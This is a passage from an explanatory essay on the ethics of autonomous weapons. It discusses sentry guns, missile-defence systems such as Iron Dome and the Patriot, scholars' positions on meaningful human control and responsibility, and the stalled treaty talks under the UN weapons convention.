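Wood admits that necessity would not rule out lethal robots if they were militarily more effective, though he thinks states must first demonstrate that advantage. This is a large concession because a man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle or detonate a bomb. Wood also lets operators give "blanket permissions" for lethal force when events move too fast for separate approvals. An operator who does so before the fighting starts is in much the same position as an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon.

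The argument must also account for the people the robot protects. If an attacker is seconds away from killing them and a shot to the leg would not stop him, killing him is necessary, whether a person or a machine fires. A defensive purpose can therefore justify lethal force, but only when people are in immediate danger and nothing less harmful would work, which will seldom be the case for a gun overlooking an empty field.

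### Guns on a border

Sentry guns are a useful test because they are defensive but fire at people. The South Korean company DoDAAM designed the Super aEgis II, a fixed gun, to assist or replace sentries watching the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe two modes. In both, the gun identifies and tracks intruders. In one it also decides by itself whether to fire, while in the other it waits for an operator's command.

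Arkin's support for guarding a perimeter there is appealing because few civilians should be in the zone and the gun will not panic. But detecting a person in an empty landscape is easier than knowing what the person wants. Someone walking south could be an infiltrator, a defector or simply lost. An intruder might also try to surrender, a problem that Sparrow thinks restricted settings do not solve.

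Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out full autonomy for sentry guns. They do not rule out a workable human veto, but they suggest that a person should approve each attack because operators of sentry guns have time to deliberate. If an intruder were detected 2 kilometres away, they would take about 22 minutes to arrive walking at 1.5 metres per second, and more than 8 minutes running at 4 metres per second. Either would give the operator time to look again, call out a warning or send a patrol, whereas the operator in the earlier missile example had 4 seconds.

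Arkin also wants human overrides, so the disagreement with him is only about what should happen when the operator doesn't respond. A gun that fires unless vetoed would kill the intruder, while a gun that needs approval would let the intruder keep walking. Requiring approval could let an incoming missile kill the people below, but it usually does little harm when one person is crossing a field, so it is the better default for a sentry gun.

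If 200 soldiers ran across the same 2 kilometres in a mass assault, a single operator would have only 2.5 seconds for each of them. The operator could instead decide once that an invasion had begun, and then watch for reasons to stop the firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini's position could allow this, but not full autonomy, however fast the attack. They prefer approval to a veto because of the time available, and they reject full autonomy because the targets are people, so the weapon's defensive purpose does not settle either question.

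### Answering an invasion with robots

Even a state with a clear right to defend itself may not be entitled to do so with robots alone. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, Roff (2015) imagines a state that faces unjust aggression and responds with only autonomous weapons. Proportionality in jus ad bellum concerns the war as a whole. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Roff counts every foreseeable harm but only those benefits connected with the just cause, such as preserving independence.

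The robots seem to make the war easier to justify, because the defender's soldiers stay safe and the harm falls on the aggressor. Roff thinks this reasoning treats the war as a single exchange. She counts the benefits and harms at every stage, and considers the war proportionate only if the total benefits at least equal the total harms. She expects two large harms at later stages. The enemy will resent being killed by a state that would not risk its own soldiers, which makes a negotiated peace less likely. Other states will also acquire such weapons, which makes further wars more likely. She concludes that the defender must be willing to risk its own people's lives first.

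Roff acknowledges that this result is counterintuitive and that her arguments are conjectural. If independence is worth 100 units and the fighting does 40 units of harm, resentment and proliferation must do more than 60 to make the war disproportionate, and Roff does not estimate that harm. Her evidence of resentment comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where remote pilots attacked suspected militants abroad. People may react differently when a country uses robots to repel an invasion. The worry about an arms race has also changed since 2015. Sparrow told Jacobin that the Russian drone used a widely available Nvidia chip, so one defender's restraint may now do little to stop the weapons spreading.

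The obvious objection is that making a state endanger soldiers it could keep safe is perverse. Roff answers that protecting them now may lead to more deaths later, but this answer is good only if her forecast is right. She also excludes human soldiers from her example so that their right to defend themselves does not affect the calculation. A border where sentry guns stand in front of occupied guard posts is a different case, because those guns protect soldiers' lives as well as territory.

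## Whether shooting down munitions escapes the objections

Most arguments against autonomous weapons concern what people owe to the human beings they attack. A rocket has no rights and cannot surrender, so a machine that shoots it down may seem to raise none of these problems. In 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini based a general model on this reasoning and concluded that Iron Dome could permissibly operate with full autonomy, but they abandoned that conclusion within two years.

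### Duties first, then consequences

The model combines arguments from duties and rights, such as the duty to keep someone accountable for a killing, with arguments from results. These can conflict. If robots would reduce deaths in one battle without making other wars more likely, an argument from results might favour letting them kill people, even though an argument from human dignity would forbid it.

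Amoroso and Tamburrini settle such conflicts with two rules. If a duty or right counts against an autonomous weapon, no expected benefit can override it. Otherwise, the consequences decide. They defend putting duties and rights first partly on legal grounds, because they regard the basic laws of war as rules that states may not set aside for a greater good.

Amoroso and Tamburrini count arms races and a greater readiness to start wars among the consequences that matter, so a weapon can fail the test without threatening anyone directly. Their example is an uncrewed underwater vehicle that trails submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The vehicle hurts nobody, but a state that could find its enemy's submarines might hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this would support a ban.

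They think Iron Dome passes because it does not target people and they expect no destabilising effect. They allow it full autonomy within areas that officers have set in advance with the laws of war in mind. If it hits people anyway, they would hold the officer who deployed it, the programmers and the manufacturers responsible for their "culpable actions or omissions". This answers Sparrow only in part, because if everyone took proper care, nobody is culpable, and any death resembles Simpson and Müller's bridge collapse.

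In this model, the absence of a human target matters more than the defensive purpose, because the arguments from duty would also not apply to an attack on an uninhabited satellite. The defensive purpose matters mainly as a sign that the weapon will not endanger peace.

Shooting down munitions may not escape the objection that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that democracies hesitate to fight partly because voters do not want soldiers to die, and that robots would weaken this restraint. They cite the American and British decisions not to attack Syria in 2013. A good missile shield could weaken the restraint too, since a government that expects to shoot down the enemy's reply may be readier to attack. Their reasoning about submarines would also seem to count against a shield that could stop nuclear retaliation. But a government whose towns are safe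 is under less pressure to invade the place the rockets come from. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not weigh these effects for Iron Dome. Having a person approve every shot would not solve the problem if the shield still worked equally well, because it would embolden its owner just as much.

They are stricter about active protection systems, which travel with vehicles and may operate near bystanders. They would switch off full autonomy and require at least a workable human veto wherever distinction or proportionality could become a problem. But these systems have a fraction of a second to react, so no crew could use the veto. In a crowded street, the crew would in effect have to switch the system off and risk being hit. The target and the purpose are the same as on an empty road, so only the danger to bystanders can explain the different verdict.

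### The supervisor returns

In 2017, Amoroso and Tamburrini dismissed the veto over Iron Dome as illusory. In 2019, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, they ruled out full autonomy for all weapons and accepted supervised operation only for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. In 2021, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they further limited supervised operation to weapons that are both defensive and anti-materiel.

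Under the 2021 proposal, a person must normally choose every target. States can agree on exceptions for particular weapons, depending on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. One sample rule covers a weapon that only defends against objects, in a sufficiently structured setting, and requires a supervisor who can override the weapon's choices. Limits set in advance are enough only if they are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

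In 2017, Iron Dome had been acceptable precisely because its limits were set in advance. The 2021 article does not mention the earlier position or explain the change, but some of its arguments could support the change. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person as a fail-safe against errors that engineers did not foresee. They point out that machines and people make different kinds of mistake. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A machine with a better overall record than soldiers could still make a disastrous error that a person would have caught. Given this uncertainty, they prefer to start with strict control and relax it by agreement.

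The change is also smaller than it looks, because Amoroso and Tamburrini altered their definition of a veto. In 2017 they counted a veto only if the operator had a manageable time to use it. Since 2019 they have required only that the supervisor "retains the power to override" the machine. Iron Dome can meet that condition even though its operator has no more time than before. In a 2019 footnote, they concede that some defences against sudden or mass attacks may have to react faster than a person can follow. They suggest a special regime for these defences, with features such as display colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

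If the supervisor must be able to stop each shot, the 2021 rule forbids Iron Dome's faster mode, although Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Iron Dome as a case where supervision might be enough. If the rule is satisfied by a stop button that nobody can press in time, it adds almost nothing to the 2017 position. The requirement makes most sense if the supervisor's job is to halt the firing once something has gone wrong, as in the earlier example of the rescue helicopter.

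### Joint responsibility and the mass attack

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) would also prohibit weapons that no person can override, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. He prefers weapons that need human approval, but he accepts some supervised weapons where weapons needing approval cannot do the job.

One of Miller's cases is an attack by a large number of crewed enemy fighters, with no civilians in the area. People could not judge each aircraft in time, but a commander could decide whether the weapon should start firing and could stop it at any point. Miller thinks this control can be enough, even though the machine might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. Because the fighters have pilots, his exception can apply even when the weapon targets people. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception would not cover this case.

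Miller's harder case involves a single attacker. An override exists, but nobody has time to make an informed decision, and firing would probably harm civilians nearby. The machine is probably wrong about the target, but if it is right, the attacker will kill a huge number of people. Miller calls this a dilemma and thinks using the weapon could be justified. The weapon is in effect fully autonomous, because nobody can make an informed decision to override it in time.

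A hypothetical case shows how much this concedes. Suppose an aircraft has a 10 percent chance of being about to kill 10,000 people and a 90 percent chance of being an airliner carrying 300. Firing would kill an average of 270 innocent people, while holding fire would result in an average of 1,000 deaths. A defensive purpose could then justify shooting at what is probably an airliner. Many people would reject that conclusion, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule against trading rights for benefits seems to forbid firing.

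Miller answers the responsibility gap by arguing that people who act together towards a shared end are each responsible for the outcome, jointly with the others. The commander, the analysts who identify targets and the operator depend on one another in this way. Armed forces can write such responsibilities into people's roles before a weapon is used, including responsibility for failing to use it. This works well for a small crew, but it is less clear that an official who shortened a training course years earlier acted jointly with the operator who later fired. Miller can hold some of these people responsible because he also counts joint omissions, and he would sometimes make the whole unit criminally liable.

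### The Patriot shootdowns

Friendly fire by American Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how widely the blame can spread. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that these were two of the system's eleven engagements in the campaign. When another battery locked on to an American F-16, the pilot destroyed the battery.

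The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic friend-or-foe query, and the Patriot crew fired. A British inquiry listed several causes, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, the condition of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, and the fact that the battery was operating on its own.

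Classification is hard to improve because a narrow definition of a missile lets some real missiles through, while a broad one misidentifies more aircraft as missiles. Even a small error rate can be disastrous when most of the traffic is friendly. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles pass a battery that recognises every missile and mistakes only one aircraft in 500 for a missile. It will fire at 10 missiles and 2 friendly aircraft, so one engagement in six is a mistake.

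The Patriot was in automatic mode, which gives operators a few seconds to veto a launch, but a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training did make the decision on the Tornado. The U.S. Army had cut training because it trusted the automatic mode, which had a high reputation after the 1991 Gulf War. According to official figures, the system destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, but a congressional report put its success rate in the war below 9 percent. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the shootdowns as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

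Bode and Watts see a wider pattern in a catalogue of 28 air defence systems. As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, until their role became "minimal but impossibly complex". They argue that militaries came to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to, and that it sets a bad precedent for other autonomous weapons. In their view, real control requires operators who understand how the system classifies targets, know what is happening around them and can question the machine's choices. Their evidence is strong on how little air defence crews can do, but weaker on whether this has changed what militaries will accept in weapons aimed at people.

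Defenders of the exception could reply that the Patriot is not purely anti-materiel, since militaries also use it against crewed aircraft. But a rule allowing it to fire only at missiles would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the battery had classified their aircraft as a missile. "Anti-materiel" describes what a weapon is meant to hit, and such a weapon can still kill people by mistake. The exception is safest for ordinary rockets and shells, which follow a predictable arc, and riskier for cruise missiles and drones, which can fly much like crewed aircraft.

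More human control does not reliably prevent these mistakes either. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The crew had been warned of cruise missiles, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would not have matched its software's criteria for a cruise missile. If so, automatic mode might have avoided the mistake.

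Requiring approval also creates risks. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from air force controllers before firing, which protected friendly pilots but left the people below more exposed. John Hawley, a U.S. Army psychologist who had long worked on the system, wrote that this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for approval.

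### Where the debris falls

Debris from even a correct interception can kill someone on the ground. When the people at risk are the same ones the system protects, most would presumably accept this small danger to avoid a much larger one.

A barracks next to a village is a harder case. If the rocket would have hit the barracks and the debris falls on the village, the interception moves the danger from soldiers to civilians. Protecting the soldiers might justify this if the benefit outweighs the risk to the villagers, but the absence of a human target does not. The villagers' rights are at stake, so Amoroso and Tamburrini's first rule should apply even though the weapon targets only objects.

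Only the officers who set up the system have time to weigh the soldiers' lives against the danger to the village, so on this point the 2017 limits, set in advance, protect people better than the 2021 supervisor. A supervisor is still useful if debris starts falling somewhere unexpected.

### Swarms and systems that learn

Miller's reasoning about a mass attack also fits drone swarms, and it is easier to accept when the attackers are uncrewed.

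Swarms also increase the risk from falling debris. If each interception has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the ground, forty interceptions have a chance of about 4 percent. That risk may be worth taking to stop forty armed drones. But if thirty of them are decoys, most of the risk comes from destroying drones that would have done little harm. Officers therefore need to judge the likely toll of the whole engagement, not just of a single shot.

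Defenders may want swarms of their own, with software that has learned to recognise hostile drones. Amoroso and Tamburrini count both swarming and learned decision-making as reasons for a person to choose each target, because they make a weapon less predictable. That is sensible for a weapon that searches for radars for hours. Against a swarm, however, the technology that makes the defence possible could also require human control that is too slow to stop the attack. States could agree on an exception, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not propose one for this case.

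An interceptor that learns may also no longer count as "automatic" in Sparrow's sense. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that Sparrow gives no measure of how complex a weapon must be to count as autonomous, so it is hard to say when an interceptor becomes autonomous. A simple weapon is also not necessarily safe. They consider the Harpy relatively simple, but it can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which civilians may move into the area.

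Miller does not think learning rules a weapon out, because a military can stop the software from learning during a mission, limit the weapon's range and firepower, and keep it away from civilians. Stopping the learning makes the weapon's behaviour steadier, but it does not remove the strange errors that worry Amoroso and Tamburrini. The software that mistook turtles for rifles had already finished its training. A supervisor could catch such an error only with separate information, such as a camera image or civilian flight data. Patriot operators saw symbols on a screen, and someone who sees only the machine's label is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

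### What governments have agreed

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive eases senior review for supervised interceptors. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the 2012 version came close to what they wanted, but they objected that senior officials could override it and that any state can rewrite its own policy. They prefer a treaty. They say the one proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable to control, but would allow anti-materiel weapons under limits that include human supervision and a veto.

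States have not adopted such a treaty. The obvious place for one is the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through, a large group of states backed binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). An expert group will instead continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). For now, the convention has no binding rule on how much supervision an interceptor needs, so each military decides for itself within the general laws of war.
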